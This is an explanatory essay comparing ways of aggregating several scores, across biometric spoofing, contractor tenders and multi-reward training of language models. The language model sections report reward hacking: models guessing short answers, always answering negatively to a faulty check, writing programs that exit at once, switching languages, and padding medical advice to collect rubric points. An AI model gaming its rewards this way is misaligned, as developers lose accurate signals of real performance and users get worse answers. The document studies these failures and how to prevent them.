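*Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* compares the two arrangements using real forgeries of face and fingerprint. Forging a single trait could defeat either arrangement, but the serial one could still offer a favourable balance of accuracy, checking time and resistance to forgery. Wild and colleagues, describing such a comparison by Akhtar and others, report a similar conclusion and add user acceptability as a benefit. Part of the serial arrangement's appeal is that many users need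 only one check.

Serial fusion resembles lexicographic ordering with slack because the first trait settles clear cases and the second counts only when the first is inconclusive. Forging only the second trait is useless unless the impostor's own first trait gives an inconclusive result, while a good enough forgery of the first trait gets the impostor in without a second check. As with the safety score, the designer should put the signal that is hardest to forge first.

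A door with fingerprint or face recognition compares each visitor's scores with fixed thresholds, while a lexicographic rule compares options with one another. The door can therefore admit everyone or no one. The score needed to get in doesn't depend on who else is waiting, so an impostor has no rivals to sabotage, and a new arrival doesn't change the slack. An impostor only has to match as well as a genuine user might on a bad day, whereas a cheating contractor has to beat the best honest bid.

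This difference also limits how far the error rates apply to a tender. The minimum rule failed in access control because the designer had to lower its threshold to accept genuine users with one bad score. A tender that hires the contractor with the best worst score has no threshold to lower. But if the housing association sets a pass mark before ranking the firms, a mark low enough to pass honest firms with one unlucky score will also pass some that should have failed.

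## Experiments that train language models on several rewards

Training a language model on several rewards is a demanding test of an aggregation rule because the training finds high-scoring responses, including simple tricks, without anybody intending to cheat, whereas in the fingerprint tests somebody had to make the fake. Most of the language model experiments come from 2026 preprints and use small models, usually with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and at most 30 billion.

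In reinforcement learning, a model tries a response, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to give responses like those that earned the most. The training algorithm accepts only one number per response, so a developer who wants answers that are both correct and short has to combine the two signals first. Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and GRPO gives each of them an *advantage*:

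advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but it can reinforce only what the model writes. A short answer turns up by chance, while a correct one may take a long chain of reasoning that the model rarely completes. The easy signal therefore starts to rise sooner, and each success makes the next one more likely.

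### Solving or guessing

Li and colleagues analyse this drift in a mathematical model with one prompt and two yes/no rewards, a hard one for correctness and an easy one, such as brevity. The language model can solve the problem, guess, or do nothing useful. Solving and guessing each earn both rewards with probability *η*. Otherwise, a guess earns only the easy reward, and a solution earns only the correctness reward with probability *ρ* and nothing with probability 1 − *ρ*.

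Suppose *η* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.9. A guess then satisfies both signals 10% of the time and the easy one alone 90% of the time. A solution satisfies both 10% of the time, correctness alone 81% and neither 9%. If each signal is worth one point and the developer adds them, a guess scores 1.1 points on average and a solution scores 1.01. Guessing comes out slightly ahead because it always earns at least one point, even though solving satisfies the correctness signal 91% of the time.

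Their first theorem covers every *symmetric* rule, meaning one that gives the same reward when the two signals swap values. The rule must also never lower the reward when a signal improves, and must pay more for one signal than for none. If *η* and *ρ* are both below 1, the probability of guessing tends to 1 as training continues, whatever the model did at the start. The guess's lead in average reward is

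(1 − *η*)(1 − *ρ*) × (reward for one signal − reward for none)

The proof compares guessing and solving case by case. When the response satisfies both signals, guessing and solving earn the same reward. Otherwise, guessing always earns the reward for one signal, while solving earns it only with probability *ρ*. Guessing therefore never earns less than solving in the same circumstances. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises.

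The theorem describes an idealised training process in which every step equals its average, and it does not predict how long training takes. With the numbers above and a model that starts by solving 45% of the time and guessing 5%, training first strengthens solving. Guessing takes more than 10,000 steps to reach 99%, or a million with other settings. A real training run might stop long before that.

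Whether the drift does harm depends on what the developer values. A developer who values brevity as much as correctness should prefer the guess. But if the true weights are 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, a solution is worth 0.83 and a guess 0.19. In general, solving is better whenever *ρ* times the true weight on correctness exceeds the true weight on the easy signal.

### Four outcomes under four rules

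With two yes/no signals, a response has four possible outcomes, so an aggregation rule is a list of four rewards. The table also shows the average reward for guessing and for solving in the example.

| Outcome | Equal-weight sum | 0.9/0.1 sum | Minimum or product | Gated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy signal met | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Easy signal only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
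| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average for guessing* | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Average for solving* | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The 0.9/0.1 sum ranks the outcomes lexicographically, with correctness first and the easy signal as the tie-breaker. The minimum and the product are the same rule here, since multiplying zeros and ones gives 1 only if both are 1. The gated rule, which Li and colleagues propose, is

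reward = correct × (1 + *λ* × easy) ÷ (1 + *λ*)

where *λ* sets the size of the bonus for the easy signal. The table uses *λ* = 1, as their main experiments do. Correctness acts as the gate.

They trained two Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems with an answer key. In one setting, the easy reward went to every response shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the other, it went to every negative final answer. This imitates a faulty automatic check, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives the chance that at least one of four attempts at a problem is correct, measured on about 1,500 problems outside the training set.

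| Reward used in training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, faulty check | 4B, brevity | 4B, faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Correctness alone | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.9/0.1 sum | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Minimum (same as product) | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Gated rule | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

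The equal-weight sum failed in all four settings. With the brevity reward, the average response shrank to 9 tokens, just enough to fill an answer template with a guessed number. With the faulty check, at least 99.9% of final answers were negative. Training on correctness alone is a fairer baseline than the untrained models, which averaged nearly 500 tokens under a limit of 512, so many of their answers were presumably cut short.

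The damage also seems hard to undo. Another method in the comparison raises the weight on the easy signal until half of the responses satisfy it, then lowers the weight. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of passing that target, so the rest of the run rewarded only correctness. Both Qwen models still ended with about the same results as under the equal-weight sum.

### How a tie-breaker takes over

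The 0.9/0.1 sum gives a correct long answer nine times the reward of a short wrong one, but it still collapsed in three of the four settings because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose eight responses to a hard problem are all wrong, and two of them are short. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and six zeros, with an average of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answers an advantage of 1.73. If instead two of the eight were correct and none were short, the rewards would be 0.9, 0.9 and six zeros, and the correct answers would also get 1.73. Because the division cancels the weight, a brevity weight of 0.1 or 0.001 gives short answers the same advantage whenever no response in the group is correct.

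A single correct answer in the group removes the effect. If one of the six long answers is right, its advantage is 2.62, and the advantage of the short wrong answers drops to −0.13. The problem therefore occurs in groups where every response scores zero on correctness, the kind of tie that a lexicographic rule breaks by its second criterion.

Such ties were common on these problems. The untrained models answered 7% and 5% of the held-out problems correctly on a single attempt. If all problems were equally hard, 57% and 67% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer at the start. The actual shares are higher because the problems vary in difficulty.

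Li and colleagues calculated how small the weight on the easy signal has to be in their two-signal model when no response can satisfy both signals. The table gives the largest safe weight as a share of the weight on correctness.

| Chance that solving works (*ρ*) | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, model starts at 85% solving | GRPO, model starts at 60% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
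| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

"None found" means that even a weight a thousandth as large as the one on correctness led to guessing. When solving works 20% of the time or less, a weight that small led to guessing even from the better starting point. A training set mixes easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

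Dropping the division would only partly fix the 0.9/0.1 sum. Its ratio is 0.11, so it would still favor guessing on any problem that the model solves less than one time in nine. The experiments include Dr.GRPO, an algorithm that leaves out the division, but only with the equal-weight sum, where it collapsed as the theorem predicts.

On the smaller model with the faulty check, training ended with nearly 100% negative answers at every tested weight on the easy signal from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed the collapse. The larger model resisted the same check at a weight of 0.1, although its accuracy before training was slightly lower. A weight that is safe on one model could therefore fail on another. Randomly dropping the easy reward for half of the groups also failed in three of the four settings.

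### When the easy signal can veto a correct answer

The theorem doesn't apply to the minimum, because the minimum doesn't reward guesses that are merely short. Even so, models trained on the minimum scored between 0.05 and 0.39, while those trained on correctness alone scored 0.48 and 0.63. Under the minimum, a correct answer that misses the easy signal gets no reward, just like a wrong one. In the example, solving and guessing both earn 0.10 on average, so the reward doesn't favour solving.

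With the faulty check, a response could earn a reward only if the true answer was negative, so on 95% of the problems the model's response had no effect on its reward. The smaller model learned something from the remaining 5% but stalled at 0.39. The larger model ended up giving negative answers 76% of the time.

With the brevity reward, answers can be both short and correct, and the minimum rewards only those answers. Training with it still produced fewer of them than training with the gated rule. On the larger model, 21% of responses were both short and correct under the minimum, compared with 33% under the gated rule. The gated rule gives half a point for a long correct answer, which keeps the model solving problems while its answers get shorter. Under the minimum, the model settled on 9-token guesses that were occasionally right.

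A floor would not fix the product here. If a failed signal counts as 0.1 instead of 0, the product of two equally weighted signals is 1 for both, 0.1 for either one and 0.01 for neither. That rule is symmetric and gives a higher reward for one signal than for none, so the theorem predicts a drift to guessing. With exponents of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the easy signal, the reward is 1 for both, 0.79 for correctness alone, 0.13 for the easy signal alone and 0.1 for neither. This is again a lexicographic ranking with the easy signal as the tie-breaker. In a group with no correct answer, GRPO would magnify the difference between 0.13 and 0.1 just as it magnifies the difference between 0.1 and 0.

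### The gated rule

Under the gated rule, every wrong answer earns zero, even if it satisfies the easy signal. If no response in a group is correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If some are correct, a guess that satisfies only the easy signal has the lowest reward in the group, so its advantage is negative. Li and colleagues prove that, for any positive *λ*, the idealised training process under this rule ends with the model solving rather than guessing, as long as solving sometimes works and guessing doesn't always satisfy both signals.

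In the mathematics experiments, the gated rule scored 0.45 to 0.63. With the brevity reward, its accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with correctness alone, and its responses were 33% and 44% shorter. The size of the bonus mattered little. On the smaller model, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as *λ* rose from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the equal-weight sum.

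The gate only withholds the reward for short wrong answers, so the model can still write them. Under the gated rule, 39% of the smaller model's responses were short and wrong, up from 7% when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

The pattern held for programming tasks, where the easy reward was for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. When the rewards were summed, models learned to write programs that exit immediately, and the chance of getting a correct program in four attempts fell to 0.00 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger. The gated rule kept that chance at about 0.34 and 0.59, the same level as training on correctness alone.

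On a 30-billion-parameter model with the faulty check, the sum matched correctness alone for most of the run, then collapsed from about 0.7 to 0.04. A test stopped early would have missed the collapse. With three signals (correctness, brevity and negative answers), the sum left accuracy below 2% on both smaller models, while the gated rule kept 82% and 90% of the accuracy achieved with correctness alone.

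The results with a brevity reward on Llama models are less one-sided. Accuracy was 77% with correctness alone and 63% to 66% with the gated rule. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the sum and the minimum still reached 55% to 62%, because the model learned to reason within the length limit. The gate makes less difference when a model can satisfy the easy signal and still do good work.

The easy signals in all these experiments are artificial. Li and colleagues built them to know which responses could satisfy both signals, and a real developer's length or style reward may be harder to exploit. The gate was also unusually reliable because it was an answer key or a set of unit tests, and no experiment let the model fake a pass. If a model could pass the gate dishonestly, the gated rule would give it the full reward, just as the lexicographic rule rewards a contractor with a forged safety score.

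Li and colleagues offer a way to choose which signal to use as the gate. They train the model briefly on each signal alone, measure how far its behaviour moves from where it started, and pick the signal that moved it least. The idea is that a signal that can be gamed pulls the model towards responses it would almost never have written before. This method chose correctness in every setting, and the easy signals moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far. But it would also choose a signal that gives every response the same score, since that signal wouldn't move the model at all, so somebody should still check that the chosen signal measures what matters. Li and colleagues also warn that little movement doesn't guarantee a good signal.

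### Changing the weights during training

A gate needs one signal that deserves priority. Other researchers keep the sum and let an algorithm set the weights.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. With the three rewards weighted equally, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. A wrong answer with the right format and length earns 2 points, while a correct answer with neither earns 1.

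Their remedy multiplies three factors to get each signal's weight. The factors grow when a signal scores below the others, fluctuates a lot, or stops improving. Average accuracy over three sets of competition problems was:

| Weights on accuracy, format and length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9% |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5% |
| 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, fixed | 45.9% |
| Adaptive | 60.7% |

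The accuracy-heavy weights did not put correctness first, because a wrong answer that satisfies format and length earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer that satisfies neither. The adaptive weights did best, though they beat the untrained model by less than 5 points. When Yuan and colleagues added the three factors used to set the weights instead of multiplying them, accuracy was 57.6%. The comparison favours multiplication only for choosing weights, since the method still adds the rewards.

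The method also gives more weight to any signal that lags. This helps when the lagging signal is accuracy, but a noisy, unimportant signal could gain weight in the same way.

Evaluating these models also means combining several objectives into one score. The paper's overall score averages accuracy, format and length, and by that score fixed equal weights beat adaptive ones, 75.4 to 66.8, despite the fall in accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the training algorithm. With equal weights, it was 37.5% under GRPO and 54.3% under PPO, an older algorithm that compares each response with a separate model's prediction instead of with the rest of a group. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, equal weights did almost as well as adaptive ones (78.9 against 79.5), although the same reward model produced both the training rewards and the test scores.

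A related problem arises when rewards vary by different amounts. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's advantage follows whichever reward varies most. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. A weighted sum depends on the units of its rewards in the same way, but here the spread of the responses sets the effective unit.

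Researchers trained a model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. After training with GRPO, 69% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 15% before training, because the model could raise its readability score by writing in another language. With their method, which standardises each reward separately within a group of outputs and then adds the results, 6% of outputs were not in Chinese.

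They also tried to repair the readability score by adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language. Under GRPO, non-Chinese output then fell to 1%, and a language model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's in 72% of comparisons, up from 33%. The new method reached 74% with the same penalty, so the choice between the two methods hardly mattered once the signal was harder to game.

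Standardising each signal gives them all equal influence, which is wrong if some matter more than others. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this and leave unequal weights to later work. On the mathematics problems, where correctness should come first, Li and colleagues found that this method collapsed in all four settings, with scores between 0.02 and 0.22. In their two-signal model, if solving works 90% of the time and groups have eight responses, the method always moves the language model from solving to guessing when the chance of satisfying both signals is below 18%. Above that, the outcome depends on where the language model starts.

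### Checklists with many criteria

Medical advice has no answer key as mathematics does, so developers often score it with a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that another language model, the judge, marks one by one. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such sums. It measured *coverage*, the score on the checklist written for each question, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote four times as much as before, and its advice to call the emergency services could come more than 2,000 characters into an answer. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

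The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and had the judge score them again. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. This is in effect a sensitivity test of the rule, and it takes far less compute than a training run.

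They then sorted the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, into a few groups. They multiplied the marks within each group, so that a group counts only if every criterion in it holds. They gave each group the sum of its criteria's weights and added the groups' results.

The regrouping changes how much reward the model gets for satisfying each criterion. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model satisfies each of them independently. Under the sum, satisfying one criterion always adds a third of the group's weight to the reward. Under the product, satisfying the third criterion adds 81% of the group's weight on average if the model satisfies each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 4% if it satisfies each of them 20% of the time. The model therefore no longer gets much reward for satisfying an easy criterion in a group that it mostly fails.

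| Reward on the medical checklist | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
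| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while new weights and shorter answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence against adding up separately marked criteria, but weaker evidence for multiplying them, because rewritten groups that gave partial credit did about as well as groups that gave all or nothing. A judge who read the whole checklist and gave one score also did about as well. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule.

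A *failure clause* in the rewritten groups describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group however good the rest of the answer is. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as repeated runs vary. Putting every criterion into one group didn't hurt appropriateness but lowered coverage to 33.5. About two-thirds of the response groups then received identical rewards, so the training algorithm could learn nothing from them.

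Every version stayed far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The groups' results are still added together, so extra material still raises the total, and even the rewritten version wrote answers three times as long as the untrained model's. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the learning. Training the same model to imitate example answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

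The harm also varied by subject. Under the sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing, and there is no firm explanation for that in the paper. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points. Language models did all the scoring, so clinicians might judge the size of the medical loss differently.

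Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but some depend on others. For example, an answer that recommends the wrong drug may deserve no credit for explaining clearly how to take it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), by Lv and colleagues, therefore applies gates between individual criteria. For each question, the method draws a graph of which criteria are prerequisites for others and which apply only when another holds. It treats the judge's marks as uncertain, and lowers the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites have probably failed. The paper reports better performance and less unearned credit on several benchmarks. The method needs to know these dependencies for every question, and checklists don't usually include them.

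## Choosing, combining and testing a rule

The gated rule did well in the mathematics experiments because responses had to match an answer key to pass. A housing association has no answer key for contractors, so it has to work out which of its signals, if any, could serve as the gate. The table collects the flip points for C, the contractor with the weakest workmanship. Each entry is the score C must exceed on that signal to win if its other scores stay the same.

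| Rule | Safety (now 85) | Quality (now 40) | Rating (now 50) | Smallest winning fake, in whole points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Impossible | 85 | 95 | 46 |
| Product | Impossible | 92.2 | Impossible | 53 |
| Lexicographic | 90 | Impossible | Impossible | 6 |

The lexicographic rule takes by far the fewest false points to beat, but a point on one signal can be much harder to fake than a point on another. As an invented example, suppose a false point costs C £500 for safety (it would have to corrupt an inspector), £100 for quality and £5 for customer rating. The first row below shows the cheapest way for C to win by faking points under each rule at these prices. Each of the other rows changes one price.

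| Price of a false point (safety, quality, rating) | Sum | Product | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500, £100, £5 | £230 | £5,300 | £3,000 |
| £500, £10, £5 | £230 | £530 | £3,000 |
| £1, £100, £5 | £230 | £5,300 | £6 |

Under the sum, C can always win with £230 of fake reviews. The lexicographic rule still works when the surveyor is easy to persuade, but gives almost no protection when contractors keep their own accident logs. It resists gaming if the signals that people can fake rank below one they can't, and if ties on that top signal are rare. If the inspector gave A and C the same safety score, C could win by faking a quality score above 60.

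The product rule suits a buyer who can't identify one signal as clearly more trustworthy than the rest. It needs scales with an upper limit, and low scores must be hard to fake, because raising an option's weakest signal increases its product the most. In the second row, C's weakest signal has become easy to fake, so the rule loses most of its protection.

The sum is still a sensible choice when nobody can tamper with the signals and gains on one criterion can offset losses on another. Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007) call such criteria compensatory in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*. Their example is running costs and investment costs, which can be converted into each other using the price of a bank loan. They argue that no such exchange rate exists between money and loss of life.

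Replacing the linear sum may matter more than which rule replaces it. *FACES* (2026), a paper on training a model to give emotional support, applied four rules to the same candidate responses, five for each of 369 prompts. Of the responses the linear sum ranked in its top quarter, 2.4% (11 responses) were critical failures. The top quarter under each of the other three rules (a geometric mean, a gated rule and a rule based on the largest shortfall from an ideal) had none. The test was small, and it did not train a model against any of the rules.

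There is no neutral way to choose a decision method. Triantaphyllou and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which Triantaphyllou and Mann tested four decision methods on random problems and found all of them inaccurate. They then used the same four methods to decide which of the four was best, with two measures of accuracy as the criteria, and the top choice under one method was a different method.

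### The limit that all the rules share

None of the three rules is safe if a signal that counts has no upper limit. Suppose a rule gives each option a score, and all but one of an option's signals are fixed. If the option's score grows without bound as the remaining signal rises, it eventually exceeds the best score among its rivals, and the option wins.

Under the sum, an option wins if its free signal exceeds (*T* − *R*) ÷ *w*, where *R* is what its other signals contribute and *w* is the free signal's weight. Under the product, the free signal must exceed (*T* ÷ *R*)^(1 ÷ *w*), where *R* is now the product of the other signals, each raised to its weight. This threshold exists unless *R* is zero, so only options with a zero in another signal can't win this way.

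Suppose the association counts positive reviews, with no maximum, and a firm scores 10 for safety and 10 for quality. To beat B, the firm needs more than 200 positive reviews under the sum and more than 3,920 under the product. If its quality score is 0, it needs more than 210 under the sum and cannot beat B under the product.

Lexicographic ordering is even easier to game on its first criterion, where a firm needs only one point more than its best rival to win. Its lower criteria are safe because a high score on them can't make up for a lower score on the first. If safety comes first, a firm with 85 for safety ranks below a firm with 86, however high its quality score.

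The argument leaves out how high the signal must go to win, which can be enormously high. Lower weights raise the value needed, as does multiplying instead of adding, but it stays finite. To withstand every possible value of a signal, a rule has to limit how much the signal can raise the result. A cap does this directly, and a gate does it by counting the signal only as a pass or a fail. The median and the minimum let one signal raise the result only as far as the option's other scores allow.

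All of these methods discard real information. A capped or gated signal no longer separates good from excellent, and the median and minimum ignore most of the scores. A curve that flattens towards a limit is a gentler cap, since it keeps high scores in order and only shrinks the differences between them. A logarithm doesn't cap a signal, because it grows without limit.

### What a cap leaves open

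The Human Development Index has limits of this kind. Its scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years and its scale for income per person from $100 to $75,000, according to UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes*. UNDP treats the lower ends as "natural zeros" and the upper ends as "aspirational targets".

Capping a reward can stop one way of gaming it and leave another. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) trains a model to propose new crystals, and part of the reward depends on how stable each crystal is compared with known competitors. Without a cap, that part grows indefinitely as the crystal's calculated energy falls, so the most extreme structure in each group scores highest. Capping it at the level of the best known competitors removed this incentive, but the model then drifted towards chemical compositions with few known competitors,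 where matching the best one is easy.

The same study shows where a gate works better. In a run with no rule against single-element crystals, they made up 53.5% of the structures that passed a benchmark's test of stability, uniqueness and novelty. The researchers closed this loophole by giving every single-element crystal the penalty reward, whatever its other scores.

A cap also does not make a signal worth having if the scored party can fill it up unaided. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents on DoorKey, a small puzzle where the agent must use a key to get through a locked door. Of 20 agents trained on the task reward alone, 11 solved it. Agents did worse when training added a bounded "satisfaction" signal that they could refill by repeating one action. When the researchers replayed agents trained with this signal, almost all of their total reward came from it. The paper limits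 this claim to one puzzle and one training setting, but the same thing can happen in a tender. If rating is capped at 80 and reviews are cheap, every firm will buy enough reviews to reach 80.

A cap can also hide gaming from the people who set it. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a video platform. The developers cut each rewrite to a maximum length before computing its reward, so text past the limit had no effect on the reward. The model's rewrites could exceed the limit more and more often while the reward looked normal. An association that caps a score should therefore record the raw score and monitor it.

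### The median

In the tests with five biometric samples, one or two forgeries barely hurt the median but did hurt the sum and the product. The median does badly on the contractors, however. The median scores are 60 for A, 70 for B and 50 for C, so B wins when all scores are genuine. But C can win with a quality score or a customer rating just above 70, compared with 85 and 95 respectively under the sum. Faking a perfect score on either signal lifts C's median from 50 to 85, its genuine safety score.

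The difference lies in what the signals measure. The five biometric samples all test whether the visitor is the person they claim to be, so genuine scores tend to agree and a single fake stands out. C's three scores measure different things. C already has one honest high score, so one fake is enough to put high scores in the majority.

The median is more useful inside a single criterion. Suppose three surveyors give C's workmanship 38, 40 and 42. If C bribes one of them to write 100, the average rises from 40 to as much as 61, while the median rises to 42 at most. For criteria that rest on expert opinion, Wierzbicki and colleagues suggest deleting the extreme marks, as in ski jumping, or using the median, and holding a second vote if the experts disagree widely.

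This protection requires two more surveyors, and it ignores a surveyor who is right when the others are wrong. If one surveyor finds a cracked beam and gives 10 while the others miss it and give 70, the median is 70. The method of Wild and colleagues averages only the marks within a chosen distance of the median. A very wide distance gives the ordinary average, and a very narrow one gives the median. With a distance of 10, marks of 38, 40 and 100 average 39, but the method would still discard the 10 for the cracked beam. A buyer who uses any of these methods should therefore have somebody look into every discarded mark.

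### A procedure

1. Rank the signals by trust and by the cost of faking. For each one, write down who produces the number, who could change it, and what a false point would cost them.
2. Set gates on the essentials. Choose signals that are hard to fake, and fix the pass marks before any bids arrive.
3. Multiply the rest, with caps and floors. If several signals measure the same thing, average them or take their median first.
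4. Compute every flip point, for each rival and each signal. Include the scores that a rival could push down on the leader's side.
5. Revise. If somebody could reach a flip point cheaply, lower the cap, pay for better checks or take the signal out, and then compute all the flip points again.

For the first step, Li and colleagues choose a signal for the gate by measuring how far training on a single signal moves a model, using text that the newly trained model writes. When they used the untrained model's text instead, the larger Qwen model seemed to move less for brevity (0.15) than for correctness (0.68), so the test would have led them to trust the wrong signal. The untrained model rarely uses the trick, so its text can't show how far the trick is from normal behaviour. A buyer who suspects fake reviews should likewise study the newest ones, written since the firms learned how the association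 scores them.

Gates on essentials have support from practice as well as theory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models, compares four ways of combining rewards and reports that only a full gate on correctness worked for a search agent. But each gate also excludes some honest bidders who happen to score badly, so a tender should have few gates. Li and colleagues' method allows only one, and they leave the case of several equally important signals to future work.

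A buyer who can't use gates openly may look for worse substitutes. Wierzbicki and colleagues describe a Polish law that made public bodies publish every criterion and weight before a tender. The organisers found that a weighted sum forced them to choose either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. Some narrowed the field with side conditions, which work as gates. Others added vague criteria such as "degree of satisfaction", which technically complied with the law but, according to Wierzbicki and colleagues, left room for hidden corruption. The paper gives no figures on how often either happened. A buyer can game a vague criterion in a weighted sum, and this won't show up in any of the calculations about contractors.

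For the third step, the Human Development Index is an example of adding first and multiplying afterwards. According to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*, the index takes the ordinary average of two measures of schooling before it multiplies education by health and income. Once the two measures are rescaled, a gain on one can therefore fully make up for an equal loss on the other.

Software can do part of the fourth step. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods* (Triantaphyllou and Sánchez, 1997) shows how to test a ranking against changes in weights and in individual scores, under both the sum and the product. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP* applies this method to a choice between houses. One house's financing score would have to rise from 27.9% to 48.3% before that house changed places with another, which the page calls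 a drastic change. Measurement error is unlikely to produce a change that large, but someone forging the score could make it almost as easily as a small one.

Tools that vary only the weights don't test the effect of a gamed score. Researchers still study sensitivity to weights, for example O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026) in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model*. According to the AIMMS manual, sensitivity information isn't available for objectives solved in order of priority, so the user has to change a score and solve the problem again.

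When there are few bidders, a spreadsheet is enough to test a rule against one gamed signal. The test sets one of a rival's signals at a time to the highest value that counts and checks whether the leader still wins.

### The procedure on the three contractors

Suppose the association trusts its inspector most, its surveyor next and the review website least. It sets a gate of 65 on safety, which all three contractors pass. It still prefers a safer firm to one that only just passes, so it keeps safety in the product with the other two signals. It also caps each signal at 80, which cuts A's safety score from 90 to 80 and C's from 85 to 80. B has no score above 80, so its product stays at 392,000. A's falls to 288,000 and C's to 160,000.

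The table gives each rival's score after its best single fake.

| Rule | B, honest | A, best fake | C, best fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no cap | 220 | 250 | 235 |
| Sum, cap of 80 | 220 | 220 | 210 |
| Product, no cap | 392,000 | 540,000 | 425,000 |
| Product, cap of 80 | 392,000 | 384,000 | 320,000 |
| Safety as a gate only, product of the other two, cap of 80 | 5,600 | 4,800 | 4,000 |

Without a cap, both rivals can beat B under either rule. With the cap, B still wins under the product, but A can tie B at 220 under the sum, in which case the tie-break decides the winner.

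The margin is thin, because a cap of 81 would let A reach 393,660 and win. Any cap from 61 to 80 protects B against a single faked score, but the association could find that range only because it knew the scores. A buyer should set the cap in advance, which means testing the rule on last year's bids and leaving some margin for error.

Using safety only as a gate holds up better against the forged score. B would then stay ahead with any cap up to 93, because A's genuine safety score of 90 would no longer count alongside its forged quality score. However, the rule would treat a firm scoring 66 for safety the same as one scoring 100.

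The cap does not protect against two forged signals at once. If A forges both quality and rating, it scores 80 on every objective, and its product is 512,000, the highest possible.

Rivals can also lower B's scores instead of raising their own. Under the capped product, A wins if it lowers B's customer rating from 70 to 51 or B's quality score from 80 to 58. A floor of 59 on every signal would prevent this too. The only change to a single signal that could then lose B the job would be a cut in its safety score from 70 to below the gate of 65. But every score would count as between 59 and 80, so C's workmanship score of 40 would count as 59, one point below A's.

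The cap most clearly hurts excellent firms. Suppose another contractor honestly scores 100 for safety, 100 for quality and 60 for rating. Its uncapped product is 600,000 and its sum is 260, both far ahead of B. With the cap, its product falls to 384,000 and it loses. Its capped scores are identical to those of A with a forged quality score, so a rule that rejects the forger must also reject the honest firm. The cap also removes any reason to raise a score above 80.

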